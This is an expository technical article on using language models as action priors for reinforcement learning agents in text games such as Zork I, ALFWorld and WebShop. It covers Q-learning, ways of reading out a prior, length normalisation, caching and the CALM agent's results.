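# Language models as action priors for reinforcement learning in text environments

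## Text environments, learned values and the idea of an action prior

A text environment is a simulation that an agent perceives and controls entirely through written language. The program prints a description of a situation, the agent types a command, and the program prints what happened and sometimes awards points. The classic examples are adventure games such as *Zork I*, whose player searches an underground empire for treasure. Newer environments simulate kitchens, school science experiments and online shops. Researchers use text environments to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

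Trial and error is slow in text environments because an agent can type so many different commands. An untrained agent has no reason to try "open door" before "eat door". A language model gives "open door" a far higher probability because it has learned from a huge body of text how people write about doors. The model can therefore supply an action prior, which is a probability distribution over actions that is available before any learning in the task. Reinforcement learning then has to find which of the plausible commands earn reward.

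### One room in *Zork I*

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) includes a record of some thirty moves by one of its trained agents. Early on, the agent has 10 points when it reaches the living room of a white house. The description mentions a doorway to the east, a nailed-up door to the west, a trophy case, a sword, a brass lantern and a large rug. The agent issues five commands before it leaves.

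| Command | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| push rug | The rug slides aside and uncovers a closed trap door | 0 |
| take all | The agent picks up the lantern and the sword | 0 |
| open trap | The trap door opens on a staircase into darkness | 0 |
| open case | The trophy case opens | 0 |
| down | The agent enters a pitch-black cellar and the trap door slams shut | 25 |

*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) describes a text game in which a monster in the cellar eats anyone who arrives without a light. To survive, the agent must fetch a lantern and enter the command "turn on lantern" before going down, but the game gives no reward for fetching it.

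Formally, a text game is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) describes its parts as a set of hidden states *S* (where the player and every object are, which doors are open), a set of text commands *A*, a transition function *T* that maps a state and a command to the next state, a set of observations *O* (the paragraphs on the screen) and a reward function *R*. Most authors add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In the living room, the state *s* contains a trap door under the rug, but the observation *o* does not mention it.

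This gap between state and observation makes it harder to choose the right action. Gu and colleagues point out that the living room can read the same before and after the player has dealt with the cellar, so an agent needs the history of the game to tell whether "down" is the right move. Agents are usually given the results of "look" and "inventory" with every observation, and many also include the last few turns.

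### Two hundred billion commands

*Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allows 697⁴, or more than 200 billion, possible four-word commands, as Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Keep CALM and Explore*. For a vocabulary of about this size, Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that perhaps 100 million commands would get past the game's parser, and only perhaps a hundred of those would change anything in a given situation.

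An action *a* is admissible in state *s* if *T*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *s*, meaning that the game understands the command and its state changes as a result. Admissibility depends on the current state, so "open trap" is inadmissible until the player has moved the rug. An admissible action can still be a bad one, such as dropping the lantern underground, which is likely to be fatal later.

Templates, patterns such as "put _ in _" whose blanks the agent fills with words from the vocabulary, can shrink the space. *Zork I* has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, which leaves 237 × 697², or about 115 million, commands. This space is two thousand times smaller, but still far too large for an agent that picks commands at random.

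### How an agent learns what pays

A policy π(*a*|*o*) gives the probability that the agent issues command *a* after reading observation *o*. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the 25 points for entering the cellar are worth 25 at the top of the stairs, 22.5 one command earlier and 20.25 two commands earlier.

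The Q-value *Q*(*o*, *a*) is the expected return from issuing command *a* and following the policy from then on. Averaging the Q-values over the policy's choices gives the value of the situation, *V*(*o*). The difference *Q*(*o*, *a*) − *V*(*o*) is the advantage, which measures how much better a command is than what the agent would do on average. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives these textbook definitions in terms of the state *s*, but a text agent has only *o* and whatever history it keeps.

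Nobody hands the agent its Q-values, so it has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing an old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, which combines the reward that just arrived with the best estimate for the next situation *o′*:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, η is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and in its first game the agent types "push rug", "open trap" and "down". The first two commands earn no reward and lead to situations still valued at 0, so their own values stay at 0. "Down" earns 25, and its value becomes 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. In the second game, "open trap" leads to a situation worth 12.5, so its value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 12.5 ≈ 5.6. In the third game, the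 value of "push rug" rises to about 2.5. The reward moves back one command per game, and only after the agent has found the whole sequence by chance.

A table of Q-values would be far too large for a real game, so agents train a neural network to reduce the squared temporal-difference error on stored experience. The standard design, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), takes the observation and one candidate command as input and outputs a Q-value for the pair. Encoding the text lets the network apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. When Gu and colleagues replaced their agent's text encoders with an arbitrary code for each state, its average score on *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1.

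An agent that always takes the command with the highest estimate may never discover a better one, so designers make it choose at random some of the time. A common rule is the softmax, which makes the probability of a command proportional to exp(*Q*). Before learning, all estimates are about equal and the choice is close to uniform. Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, count more than 14 admissible actions per step on average in the harder games. An agent choosing uniformly among 15 commands at each step has a 1 in 3,375 chance of typing three particular commands in a row. If outside guidance raised the probability of each correct command to a hypothetical one quarter, the chance would be 1 in 64, and the agent would need far fewer attempts on average to find the sequence.

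Rewards can also mislead an agent. Shi and colleagues use the trap door in *Zork I* as their example of a bottleneck. Going through it earns an immediate reward, but an agent that has skipped the unrewarded preparation then dies. The update above will teach an agent to rush downstairs without the lantern, because 25 points followed by death is still a higher return than 0.

### The prior and other uses of a language model

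Yao and colleagues trained a language model, CALM, on transcripts of people playing other text games. For the living room, its suggestions include "east", "open case", "get rug" and "move rug". All of these are reasonable things to try, but only "move rug", which the game treats like "push rug", uncovers the way down. A player couldn't know this in advance from general knowledge, although the nailed-up door is a hint to look elsewhere.

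A prior *p*(*a*|*o*) measures how plausible a command is given the text, while a Q-value measures how much reward has followed that command. If the prior is frozen, meaning that the language model's parameters stay fixed during learning, a command's probability given the same text doesn't change however many games the agent plays. The Q-value is uninformative at first but becomes the better guide if the agent gets enough experience.

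Researchers also put language models to three other uses in these environments, and it is easy to confuse them with a prior.

A language model can be the whole agent. *Playing With AI* (2026) prompts a chat model to reply with only the next *Zork* command, which goes straight into the game. There are no Q-values, and the score doesn't update the model's parameters. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) also uses the language model as the policy, but updates its parameters with the rewards. In that method, the model's original preferences act as a prior only at the start, and training then overwrites them.

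A language model can also supply the reward by scoring what the agent did. Yang and colleagues review many such "LLM-as-judge" schemes. When the model serves as a prior, its mistakes make the agent waste time on poor commands, but the game's own points can still correct this as long as the good commands keep some probability. Mistakes in the reward change what the agent is learning to achieve, so more experience only makes it better at the wrong thing.

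Finally, a language model can serve as a text encoder, which turns observations and commands into lists of numbers for the Q-network. An encoder does not rank commands. One agent can use both an action prior and an encoder. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) sample candidate actions from one language model and use another, the older and smaller BERT, to encode states and actions for the Q-network. They keep the weights of both models fixed.

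### Six environments

Jericho, a framework built by Hausknecht and colleagues, connects learning agents to more than thirty adventure games written for people, including *Zork I*. The reward is the game's own score. Each game has its own rules, plot and vocabulary.

ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of household chores in simulated rooms, such as heating an object and putting it in its place. It has six types of chore and 3,553 training tasks, with separate test tasks in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The reward is 1 on completion and 0 at every other step, according to *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025). Shi and colleagues (2025) described language-model agents as scoring close to the maximum on it.

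*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a text version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agent sees part of a small kitchen and issues commands such as "pick up the tomato" until it has delivered a dish. Yan and colleagues use two of its tasks, a plate of chopped tomato and a tomato and lettuce salad. This version gives a reward for delivery and smaller rewards along the way.

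Carta and colleagues made BabyAI-Text by rewriting an existing grid world in words, keeping its sparse reward. The agent finds and moves objects using only the commands "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle".

ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has 30 tasks from the elementary school science curriculum, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb. Its 25 kinds of action combine with objects to form about 200,000 possible commands at each step. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for intermediate goals.

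WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) scraped from Amazon. The agent receives a shopping request, searches, clicks through pages and buys a product. Its only reward comes after the purchase. If the request names two attributes as well as a colour and a maximum price, buying a product of the right type that meets every requirement except the colour gives a reward of 3/4.

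### Who lists the admissible actions

Some experiments give the agent a list of the commands that will work. This help varies between environments and between papers on the same environment, which makes results harder to compare. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the help given in several environments.

| Environment | Help with the choice of command |
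|---|---|
| Jericho | A list on request |
| ALFWorld | Yan and colleagues work with the admissible actions, at most 50; Xi and colleagues give no list |
| Text Overcooked | Tan and colleagues have the model score every valid action; there are at most 8 |
| BabyAI-Text | The same six commands at every step, whether or not they would have any effect |
| ScienceWorld | The simulator can supply a list; the training prompt in *State2State* (2026) includes one |
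| WebShop | The page shows the buttons; the agent must write its own search queries |

Without a list of valid commands, a prior must both produce commands that the program accepts and rank them. ALFWorld responds to a bad command only with "Nothing happens", and Shridhar and colleagues report that an agent that always picks its top choice tends to repeat the mistake. With a list, the prior only has to rank the commands. It is doubtful that it can do even this in BabyAI-Text, since whether to turn left depends on where things are on the grid, and Tan and colleagues object that such primitive commands carry too little meaning to draw on what a language model knows.

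Jericho finds its list by brute force. It saves the game, fills every template with the objects in view, tries each resulting command, checks whether the world changed and restores the saved game. The method is slow and occasionally misses a command. Yao and colleagues note that it runs no faster than generating suggestions with their language model, and that games outside Jericho may not provide such a list.

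Giving an agent a list of valid commands improves its score considerably. Hausknecht and colleagues compared DRRN, which estimates Q-values only for listed commands, with an agent that chooses among all templates and words and uses the list only as a training signal. Across 32 games, DRRN reached 10.7% of the maximum score and the other agent reached 6.1%. Part of the benefit comes from leaked information, because a list that contains "push rug" draws attention to the rug. In the game transcript that Gu and colleagues print, the agent drives off a cyclops by typing "odysse", short for Odysseus, who blinded a cyclops in Homer. A human player has to think of the name, while an agent with the list has to notice it among the options.

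### Three ways for a situation to be new

The mildest kind of novelty is a new task in a known environment, such as a held-out chore in ALFWorld or a substance that the ScienceWorld agent has never had to melt. The commands and rules stay the same, but the goal or the objects change. The plausible actions in a kitchen hardly change with the chore, so a prior should still work well, whereas Q-values learned for one goal may favor the wrong actions for another.

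An environment can also look familiar but follow unexpected rules. In the Overcooked kitchen of Tan and colleagues, a cutting board holds only one item at a time. A language model with a prior based on ordinary kitchens may keep trying to put the lettuce next to the tomato. The prior itself is wrong here, and the agent needs experience to correct it.

The third possibility is a different environment, as when an agent trained in WebShop has to do chores in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues break this shift down into background knowledge, observations and the form of the actions, each of which can change independently. A Q-network that has only scored shop buttons is of little use for household tasks, but a general language model can at least understand the description of a room.

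All three kinds describe what is new to the learner, but the language model may have already seen it in training. *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on *Zork I* and found that it could already describe the game and its goal, though it invented scenes when asked for a walkthrough. A good prior on a famous game may therefore reflect common sense or partial recall of text about that game.

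## How a language model's preferences become action probabilities

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, the words and pieces of words that it reads and writes one at a time, but an agent needs probabilities for whole commands. Researchers use several rules to convert token probabilities into command probabilities, and the results can differ widely. In one kitchen scene that Tan and colleagues analyse, the same model gives the right command a probability of 0.1% under one rule and 20% under another.

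Most of the rules use log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities. The log-probability is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.7 for 0.5, and about −4.6 for 0.01. A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

### Five ways to read out a prior

| Method | What the model receives | What it returns | Typical error |
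|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | The observation | The k likeliest commands it can find, with their probabilities | Commands that the environment rejects; a bias towards short commands |
| Free text with mapping | The observation, usually with the legal actions | A piece of text, which a rule matches to a legal action | Text that fits no legal action; good actions that a few samples miss |
| Scoring listed actions | The observation followed by each listed action in turn | A probability for every action | A bias towards short commands and familiar wording |
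| Index of an action | The observation and a numbered list | A probability for each number | No value for numbers outside the top few; a bias towards certain places in the list |
| Stated confidence | The observation and a request for scores | A number from 0 to 100 for each action | Numbers that don't match the model's actual choices |

Beam search builds several commands in parallel. At each step it extends every unfinished command with likely next tokens and keeps only the few results with the highest total probability, which is the product of their token probabilities. Suppose a model starts a command with "open" at 0.5 and "push" at 0.4, and that the best continuations are "case" at 0.3 and "rug" at 0.9. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produces "open case", with a total probability of 0.15. A beam of two also keeps "push" and finds "push rug", at 0.36. Yao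 and colleagues' CALM generates its commands this way. The method doesn't need a list of admissible actions, but it can generate commands that the game rejects.

Yan and colleagues let the model write freely and then map the text to a legal action with a simple rule. If *y* is the text and *m* is the mapping rule, the prior is

$$p(a|o) = \sum_y m(a|y)\,\mathrm{LM}(y|o)$$

In practice they estimate this sum from a few samples, usually five. In one of their examples, from ALFWorld, the agent is in the middle of a room and has to put a cellphone on an armchair. The prompt lists ten legal actions, eight of which are "go to" some piece of furniture. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, returns five texts. Two begin with "look", which is legal. Two begin with "open drawer 2" and one is "take cd 2 from sidetable 2", neither of which is legal from the agent's position. The mapping rule has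 to turn these three texts into legal actions, so the resulting prior depends a good deal on the rule. The estimate is also coarse with so few samples. An action with a probability of 10% is missing from all five samples 59% of the time, and the estimated prior then gives it zero probability.

To score actions, a program appends each command from a list of legal commands to the observation and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the command's tokens. TWOSOME, the method of Tan and colleagues, does this and converts the results into probabilities that sum to 1. The agent can never issue an illegal command, because the program scores only legal ones. Scoring requires access to the model's token probabilities for text it didn't write.

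Asking for an index requires less access to the model. Shi and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the list of valid actions, ask for the index of the best one, and read the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at that position. Because every action has a short label, the length of the command no longer affects its score. Any preference the model has for particular numbers or list positions does affect it, but an experimenter can average this out by shuffling the list and running more queries.

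Some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. For these, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ask the model to state its confidence. For Jericho games, they ask for several actions from the valid list, each with a reason and a whole number from 0 to 100, with the numbers adding up to 100. When a model does reveal token probabilities, they use the index method. They don't report how closely the two sets of numbers agree in the same situation. Shi and colleagues also list stated probabilities as a substitute, along with sampling many answers and counting them. Until somebody compares the methods on the same game states, there is little reason to expect a result from one to hold for another.

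### Why long commands lose

A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so every extra token lowers it. A two-token command whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5² = 0.25, while a five-token command whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 scores only 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, although each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing each command's log-probability by its number of tokens gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for the short command and ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for the long one, which ranks the long command higher.

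Tan and colleagues call this token normalisation. They also propose word normalisation, which divides by the number of words:

$$\text{token: } \frac{\log P(a|o)}{N_a} \qquad\qquad \text{word: } \frac{\log P(a|o)}{W_a}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the command and *W* is the number of words. In both cases the program then rescales the scores to sum to 1 over all the listed commands.

The next table shows the effect in the kitchen scene above. The agent is making a tomato and lettuce salad and is carrying an unchopped tomato, so it should take the tomato to a cutting board. The model is LLaMA-7B before any training in the game. The table includes four of the eight commands.

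| Command | Tokens | Words | No normalisation | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve the dish | 4 | 3 | 49.0% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| pick up the lettuce | 5 | 4 | 31.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| put the tomato on the first cutting board | 9 | 8 | 0.11% | 17.1% | 20.1% |
| put the tomato on the second cutting board | 9 | 8 | 0.07% | 16.3% | 19.1% |

Without normalisation, the agent would put the tomato on the first board about once in 900 visits to this situation. About half the time it would serve an unchopped tomato and lose 0.1 points. Much of the first board's low score comes from the token "first", which the model gives a probability of only 0.43% after "put the tomato on the", perhaps because people rarely number their cutting boards. This token divides the score by more than 200 when the probabilities are multiplied, but only by about 2 when the score is their geometric mean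 over eight words.

Dividing a command's log-probability by its number of tokens favours commands whose words split into several tokens, because the later tokens in a word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first token usually gets a probability between 0 and 20%, but the second gets 90 to 99% once the first is there. Word normalisation divides by the number of words instead, so each word counts as one unit.

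Neither correction reliably gives the right command the highest probability. At the last step of the simpler tomato salad task, the agent holds a bowl of chopped tomato and only needs to serve it. "Serve the dish" gets 20.5% without normalisation, 18.0% with token normalisation and 15.2% with word normalisation. "Put the bowl on the cutting board", which is useless here, rises from 19.9% to 34.4% and then to 40.8%. Long commands often end in easily predicted words, such as "board" after "cutting", which raise their average score. The uncorrected scores are no better here, since they give the highest probability, 58%, to "take the bowl", which the agent is already carrying. Tan and colleagues' main evidence for word normalisation is that agents using it learned more steadily in reinforcement learning runs than agents using the alternatives.

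Both the wording and the length of a command affect its score. Tan and colleagues found that "pick up tomato" does worse than "pick up the tomato", because the model rarely sees the noun without its article. Words that already appear in the prompt become more likely, so the researchers mention useful ingredients there more than once. They also word some commands to make them less likely. In the salad task, they changed "take the bowl" to "take the empty bowl", because an agent that picks up a bowl at the start can do nothing useful with it. At the first step of that task, the token "empty" gets a probability of 0.14%, and the whole command gets 0.7% before normalisation. These choices improve the prior, but some of the improvement comes from the researchers' knowledge of the game, so a comparison with an agent that learns from scratch overstates the language model's contribution.

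### Softmax temperature

The last step of most read-out methods is a softmax over the scores ℓ, with a temperature *T*:

$$p(a|o) = \frac{\exp(\ell_a/T)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\ell_{a'}/T)}$$

The temperature controls how strongly differences between scores affect the action probabilities. If the scores are log-probabilities, *T* = 1 keeps the ratios between the model's probabilities. A lower temperature moves probability towards the top action, and a higher one spreads it out. Using the same temperature for all actions preserves their order. Length normalisation can change the order because it effectively gives each command a temperature equal to its length. This is also why the normalised columns in the table above are much flatter than the raw one.

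Shi and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by a temperature of 5. If two actions differ by 4 in log-probability, one is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the other under the model. Dividing by 5 reduces the gap to 0.8 and the ratio to e^0.8 ≈ 2.2. Actions whose index isn't among the 20 likeliest tokens get a log-probability of −10. Suppose there are 15 actions and the model puts practically all its probability on one of them, while the other 14 are absent from the top 20. At a temperature of 1, the favourite would get 99.9%. At 5, it gets about 35%, and each of the others gets 4.7%, which is not far below the 6.7% of a uniform choice. The higher temperature weakens the prior, so the right action keeps a reasonable probability even when the model is confidently wrong.

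Giving actions outside the model's top 20 tokens a log-probability of −10 can rank them above actions in the top 20. This can happen when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, leaving others in the top 20 with log-probabilities below −10.

The input to the softmax also matters. Yan and colleagues compared free text with scoring on pick-and-place tasks in ALFWorld. The same 7-billion-parameter model won 19% of the games with free text and none with scoring, so they used free text from then on. But their printed scoring formula exponentiates each command's probability, whereas the usual softmax exponentiates its log-probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and about 2.7. With 50 admissible actions, a command with a probability of 1 would end up with only about 5%, and commands with the tiny probabilities typical of whole phrases would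 come out almost equal. If the code follows the printed formula, the scoring agent was choosing nearly at random, and its failure is weak evidence against scoring.

Stated confidences raise the same problem. Li and colleagues convert them into logits, the scores passed to a softmax, and the logits in their printed examples all lie between 0.3 and 0.95. In a very noisy room in *Zork I*, the model's score is 0.92 for "take platinum bar" and 0.30 for "echo", the odd command that quiets the room. After the softmax, the wrong action is only 1.9 times as likely as the right one. Log-probabilities cover a much wider range, so the same learned correction would have far less effect on them.

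Li and colleagues also consider actions that the agent remembers from earlier games but the model didn't propose, and they start these at a "neutral" score of 0. The printed confidence scores are all above 0, while log-probabilities can't be. Unless the code rescales the log-probabilities first, a remembered action therefore starts as the least likely candidate with confidence scores and the most likely with log-probabilities.

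### The cost of asking at every step

A small Q-network can choose a command almost instantly, while a language model takes a noticeable fraction of a second. The amount of computation depends on the read-out method. Asking the model for an action's index takes one query, however many actions are listed. Generating free text takes one query per sample. Scoring runs every listed action through the model, up to 50 per step in ALFWorld. Tan and colleagues call this a major limitation of TWOSOME because it multiplies the computation and forces them to train on small batches.

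A frozen prior never changes for the same text, so a program can store it and use it again without any loss when exactly the same text comes back. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, go further and reuse a stored prior when the new situation is merely similar. Their agent works as follows:

1. A small neural network turns the description of the situation into a list of numbers, its embedding.
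2. The program compares the embedding with those in the cache by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
3. If the best match is above a threshold, the agent uses the stored prior and doesn't query the model.
4. Otherwise it queries the model and adds the new prior to the cache.

Two descriptions of a kitchen with a clean apple and a closed fridge, one using "the counter" and the other "a countertop", have a similarity of 0.98, so the agent reuses the prior. Descriptions of a player who faces a closed safe holding a key and one who faces it empty-handed have a similarity of 0.65, so the agent queries the language model again, which it needs to do because the key changes which actions are worth trying.

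The threshold starts at 0.8, but the program adjusts it during training and can lower it to 0.5, where the two safes would count as the same situation. The adjustment rule, as printed, lowers the threshold when the agent's temporal-difference errors are large. Shihab and colleagues say this demands stricter matches, but a lower threshold allows looser ones.

The cache cuts the agent's queries by a factor of 3.8 in TextWorld, a generator of simple text games, 4.0 in WebShop, 4.2 in ALFWorld and 4.7 in BabyAI. On a consumer graphics card, a step takes about 378 milliseconds with a query every time and about 89 with the cache. Reusing a prior takes 19 milliseconds and getting a new one takes 349, and the agent reuses a prior in 78% of cases. Shihab and colleagues call the 89 milliseconds a median, but it must be an average, since the median step reuses a prior. Over half a million steps, the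 cache reduces the running time from about two days to half a day.

It is less clear how much performance the agent loses by caching. Shihab and colleagues report that it keeps 96 to 98% of its uncached performance, but their main results compare it with RAP, a different agent that plans by searching through the model's predictions. Their experiments on learning from a fixed set of recorded ALFWorld games provide a cleaner test. An agent that queried the model every time reached 0.61 of an expert's performance. One with the adaptive cache reached 0.62 with 26% of the queries, and one with a fixed cache reached 0.58 with 31%. These results suggest that the adaptive cache reduces performance little, if at all, at least in ALFWorld.

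Shihab and colleagues also offer a theorem on how far a cached prior can shift the agent's behaviour. Their agent chooses commands in proportion to the prior times exp(*Q*/τ), where τ is a temperature for the Q-values. They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of two distributions, which is 0 when the two are identical. Let κ be the largest difference between the cached and the fresh log-probability of any action, let ε be the largest error in the Q-values, and let *x* = κ + ε/τ. If μ(*s*) is how often the agent visits the state, the printed bound is

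$$D_{KL} \le \frac{x}{1-e^{-x}}\left(1+\frac{\mu(s)}{\mathbb{E}[\mu]}\right)$$

The fraction approaches 1 as *x* approaches 0 and is greater than 1 everywhere else, and the bracket is never below 1. The bound is therefore at least 1, even with a perfect cache and perfect Q-values, when the true divergence is 0. Shihab and colleagues report a bound of 0.51 halfway through training in ALFWorld, where the measured divergence was 0.43, so the 0.51 can't have come from the printed formula.

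A simpler bound on the KL divergence is 2*x*, where *x* is the most that using the cached prior and the estimated Q-values can change any command's log-score. The logarithm of the normalising sum also changes by at most *x*, so no command's log-probability can change by more than 2*x*. Shihab and colleagues call this the "naive" bound and report a value of 1.14 at the same point in training. It shrinks to 0 as the cache and the Q-values improve, but it depends on the action with the largest error in the state. If the cached prior gives "open safe" 0.01% because the agent had no key at the time, and a fresh query would give it 1%, κ is already 4.6 and the bound is at least 9.2, which is too high to guarantee anything useful.

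## Exploring only the actions the model proposes

The simplest way to use an action prior is to let the agent choose only from commands the language model proposes. In each situation, the model proposes a short list of *k* commands, called the candidate set *C*.

The restriction enters the algorithm in two places. The agent explores by choosing among the candidates, and the Q-learning update takes its maximum over the candidates for the next situation. The target, the value towards which the update moves the old estimate, becomes

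$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in C(o')} Q(o',a')$$

Ordinary Q-learning updates its value estimates using the maximum over every available action. If designers restricted only exploration to the model's proposals, that maximum would still include estimates for commands the agent never tries. An overestimate for one of these commands would spread to the values of earlier situations, and the agent would never gather the experience to correct it.

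### What a short list gains

Suppose a task needs four particular commands in a row and the environment accepts 50 commands at each step, the most that ALFWorld allows. An agent choosing uniformly among all 50 gets the four right with probability (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million. If it instead chooses uniformly among five different commands proposed by the model, and the right one is always among them, the probability is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, which is 10,000 times higher. In 1,000 attempts, the agent using the model's proposals should succeed once or twice, while the agent choosing among all 50 commands will almost certainly never receive a reward.

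Each further step multiplies the advantage by 10, so short lists help most in long tasks with rare rewards. But the calculation is valid only if every list contains the right command. If one of the four lists lacks it, the probability of success is zero.

### CALM

Most later work on this method in Jericho refers back to CALM, the language model that Yao and colleagues trained in 2020. They combined it with DRRN, the standard Q-network for text games, as follows:

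1. They took GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play text games. The model learned to predict the players' next command from the current observation and the turn before it.
2. In each new situation, a beam search 40 commands wide returns the 30 likeliest commands.
3. A small classifier judges from the game's replies which commands the game has rejected, and the program removes these from the list.
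4. DRRN estimates a Q-value for each remaining command, and the agent picks one by softmax.
5. DRRN learns from stored experience, using the restricted target above.

CALM's parameters stayed fixed during play because Yao and colleagues feared that further training would overfit the model to one game and erase its general knowledge.

Thirty proposals can amount to far fewer than thirty different actions. In a published excerpt from a game of *Zork I*, between 7 and 14 proposals pass the classifier at each step, and several of them do the same thing. When the agent is up a tree beside a nest with a jewelled egg, it has seven options. Three of them are "get egg", "take egg" and "eat egg", which have Q-values of 17.03, 17.02 and 16.99. The agent types "eat egg" and still gets the 5 points for taking the egg, because the game picks it up before refusing to let the player eat it.

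Yao and colleagues tested CALM's agent on 28 Jericho games that were absent from the training transcripts. They ran it five times on each game, for a million steps per run, and scored each run by its average over the last 100 episodes. Across the games, the agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score. NAIL, an agent that plays by handwritten rules and also gets no list of admissible actions, averaged 5.6%.

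CALM's entire lead over NAIL comes from four games: *Detective*, *Snacktime*, *Inhumane* and *Library*. On the other 24, NAIL scores about one percentage point higher on average. *Detective* alone contributes almost a third of CALM's 9.4% average. Averages on Jericho therefore depend heavily on which games are included. CALM averages 20.1% on the ten games used by Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues, who reran it in *Language Model-In-The-Loop* (2023), and 12.6% on the ten used in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

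The variants in the next table show which parts of the design matter. Yao and colleagues ran most of them only once per game, so differences of a point or less mean little.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| CALM, 30 proposals | 9.4% |
| 10 proposals | 5.6% |
| 20 proposals | 9.6% |
| 40 proposals | 9.2% |
| Trained on a fifth of the transcripts | 8.1% |
| No pretraining, transcripts only | 6.8% |
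| Random choice among the 30 proposals | 1.8% |
| DRRN with Jericho's list of admissible actions | 13.0% |

GPT-2 needs both pretraining on general text and training on the transcripts. Without the transcripts, it produced nothing the games could parse. When trained only on the transcripts, it learned the form of a command but scored 11.3 on *Zork I*, compared with 30.4 when it had both.

Comparison with the 1.8% for random choice shows how much the Q-network adds. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues ran a complementary test with an agent that always issued the language model's top-ranked command. It averaged 1.1% on their ten games, while the same model with a Q-network reached 20.1%. The model is therefore useful for proposing commands, but its ranking is almost useless for choosing among them.

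The agent scores low with 10 proposals mostly because they leave out commands it needs. Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's 10 most likely commands are usually simple and common, such as "east" or "get" with an object, and that more complex commands only appear further down the list. The agent scored 0 in both *Enchanter* and *Snacktime* with 10 proposals, and about 19 in each with 30. Increasing the number from 30 to 40 didn't raise scores further on average, since the Q-network then had more poor commands to rule out.

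### What thirty proposals leave out

CALM's top 15 proposals contain only about 30% of the admissible actions along Jericho's walkthroughs, and its top 30 contain about 40%. Missing most admissible actions does little harm if the missing ones are useless. For example, Jericho's list of admissible actions for the living room in *Zork I* includes "throw rope at egg" and "throw knife at lantern", which no sensible player would try. The table compares CALM with DRRN, which chooses directly from Jericho's list, and KG-A2C, which learns from the list which commands to generate.

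| Game | Maximum | CALM | KG-A2C | DRRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 360 | 289.7 | 207.9 | 197.8 |
| Inhumane | 90 | 25.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Snacktime | 50 | 19.4 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Pentari | 70 | 0 | 50.7 | 27.2 |
| Adventureland | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20.6 |
| The Acorn Court | 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 10 |
| The Temple | 35 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Zenon | 20 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

CALM beat both of the other agents in 8 of the 28 games, including the first three in the table. In the last five games in the table, it scored 0 while at least one of the others scored. The most likely reason is that the model didn't propose a command the agent needed, but the agent may also have had the right command and never learned to use it.

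To test whether the proposals hold the agent back, Yao and colleagues looked at the highest score it reached in each game while exploring. If the agent could repeat those scores, it would average 14.7%. That is above DRRN's 13.0%, so they attribute much of the problem to the learning. The comparison favors CALM, because the 13.0% is DRRN's score at the end of training, not the highest it reached.

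CALM's list of proposed actions depends on the previous turn, so it can omit an action that it suggests at other times in the same room. In the living room, CALM sometimes suggests "move rug". In another record from that room, the player has just picked up the sword, and the thirty proposals include "get rug", "take rug" and "wear sword", but nothing that would move the rug. Three commands later, in the dark cellar, the list includes "turn off lamp" but not "turn on lantern".

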